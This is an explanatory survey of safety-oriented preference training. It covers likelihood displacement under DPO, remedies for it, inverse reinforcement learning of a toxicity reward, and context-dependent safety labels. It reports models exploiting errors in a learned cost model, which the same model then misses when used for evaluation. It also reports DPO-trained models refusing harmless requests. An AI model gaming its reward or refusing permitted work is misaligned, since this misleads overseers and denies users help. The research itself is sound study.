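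Suppose that a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and that training should make it prefer "No" to "Never". Inside the model, the answers lie on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training can only shift the model along this scale. Since "No" is nearer to agreement than "Never", favouring it means shifting towards agreement. A shift of $\log 2$ divides the weight of "Never" by four, halves that of "No" and doubles that of "Yes". After rescaling, the probabilities are:

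| Answer | Before | After | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 48% | 33% | 60% |
| Never (rejected) | 32% | 11% | 20% |
| Yes | 20% | 56% | 20% |

"No" is three times as likely as "Never" in both of the last two columns, so DPO's loss is the same for both.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. The paper reproduced it by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability moved to variants such as "yes".

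A larger experiment used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also lowered the probability of the other and made compliance more likely.

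Razin and colleagues identify the troublesome pairs with a similarity score,

$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The higher the score, the more the preferred answer tends to lose. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a term that clones good answers also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

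Discarding 95% of the data is a high price, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the need to drop difficult pairs. Its training method outperformed earlier changes to the loss, though on general preferences and not on safety. Several other remedies also keep the pairs:

- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two answers. In the example, "No" and "Never" would keep their combined 80%, which gives the intended result.
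- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts the push against the rejected answer according to the current probabilities of the pair.
- Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, raise the preferred answer's probability directly, but found that this narrows the gap between the two answers.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that displacement still occurs in safety training. It affected both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels. SafeDPO swaps the answers in a pair if only the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It keeps pairs of two safe answers, and these can be as similar as two refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa's remedy adds a penalty for moving either answer's probability away from its original value:

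$$\sum_{y \in \{y^+,\, y^-\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12 \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

In the example, this penalty is 0.15 for the displaced result and 0.03 for the intended one, so training can now tell them apart.

Across eight models, DPO and SafeDPO made harmful answers rare but also led the models to refuse more harmless requests and give poorer answers. The new method was nearly as safe without these side effects. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and used published defaults for the others. DPO made models refuse too much here but too little in Razin and colleagues' experiment, probably because most of the pairs in that experiment contained two refusals.

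### Learning from pairs that a reward model misjudges

Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate what an existing model's training rewarded. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Failures* on small models they had trained with a known reward to avoid toxic text. They collected 20,000 pairs of completions, one from the original model and one from the trained model, and treated the trained model's as preferred. An ordinary method looks for a reward that scores the preferred completion higher by at least a set margin in every pair.

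The method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It requires a larger margin on these pairs and learns the correction in a separate component, which it adds to the main reward. It covers many pairs early in training and only the worst ones later. A second version defines failures by toxicity labels instead.

On 10,000 human-labelled comments, the version without labels classified 82% correctly, compared with 77% for an ordinary method. The gain was largest for obscene and insulting comments. When the researchers used the recovered reward to train a model afresh, about 6% of its output was toxic, compared with 9% using a reward recovered by the ordinary method and 4% using the true reward.

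Better classification did not always mean a more faithful reward. The two versions without labels learned rewards farther from the true reward (distances of 0.82 and 0.85) than the ordinary methods did (0.69 and 0.71). Only the versions with toxicity labels came closer than the ordinary methods, at 0.63 and 0.67. These scores contradict the paper's text, which reports the lowest error for the version without labels.

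Patel and colleagues proved that requiring larger margins leaves fewer candidate rewards, but any stricter requirement does this, even a mistaken one. If the trained model wrote the more toxic completion in some pair, a correct reward would appear to rank that pair wrongly, and the method would focus most on correcting that ranking. The authors acknowledge that the method can misclassify an ambiguous preference as an error.

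### Context and the missing failure state

Whether an answer is safe can depend on who is asking, unlike whether a robot has hit a wall. Instructions for picking a lock could help a locksmith's apprentice or a burglar, and the text so far may not show which of them is asking. The same answer can therefore deserve different labels in the same observed state. Pandit and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling any answer that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and leave intent to future work. This makes the labels more consistent but forbids answers that many users could safely receive. Dai and colleagues' method covers only single exchanges, so it cannot use earlier turns of a conversation to judge intent.

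Text also seldom has a failure state that a program can measure. Any harm usually comes later, when someone acts on the answer, so researchers ask people or another model to judge the text and count the violations. On 120 prompts designed to get past safety training, Pandit and colleagues counted 98 unsafe answers from Safe RLHF and 14 from their own model. They judged the answers with the same cost model they had used to train their model, so any errors in the cost model that their model had learned to exploit would not have shown up in the count. In the robot experiments, a simulator could check the true constraint independently of the learned one.

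The recovery test in CERES also has no close counterpart in language models. A program can return to any earlier point in a text and try a different continuation, but there is no crash to detect, so the new text must also be judged.
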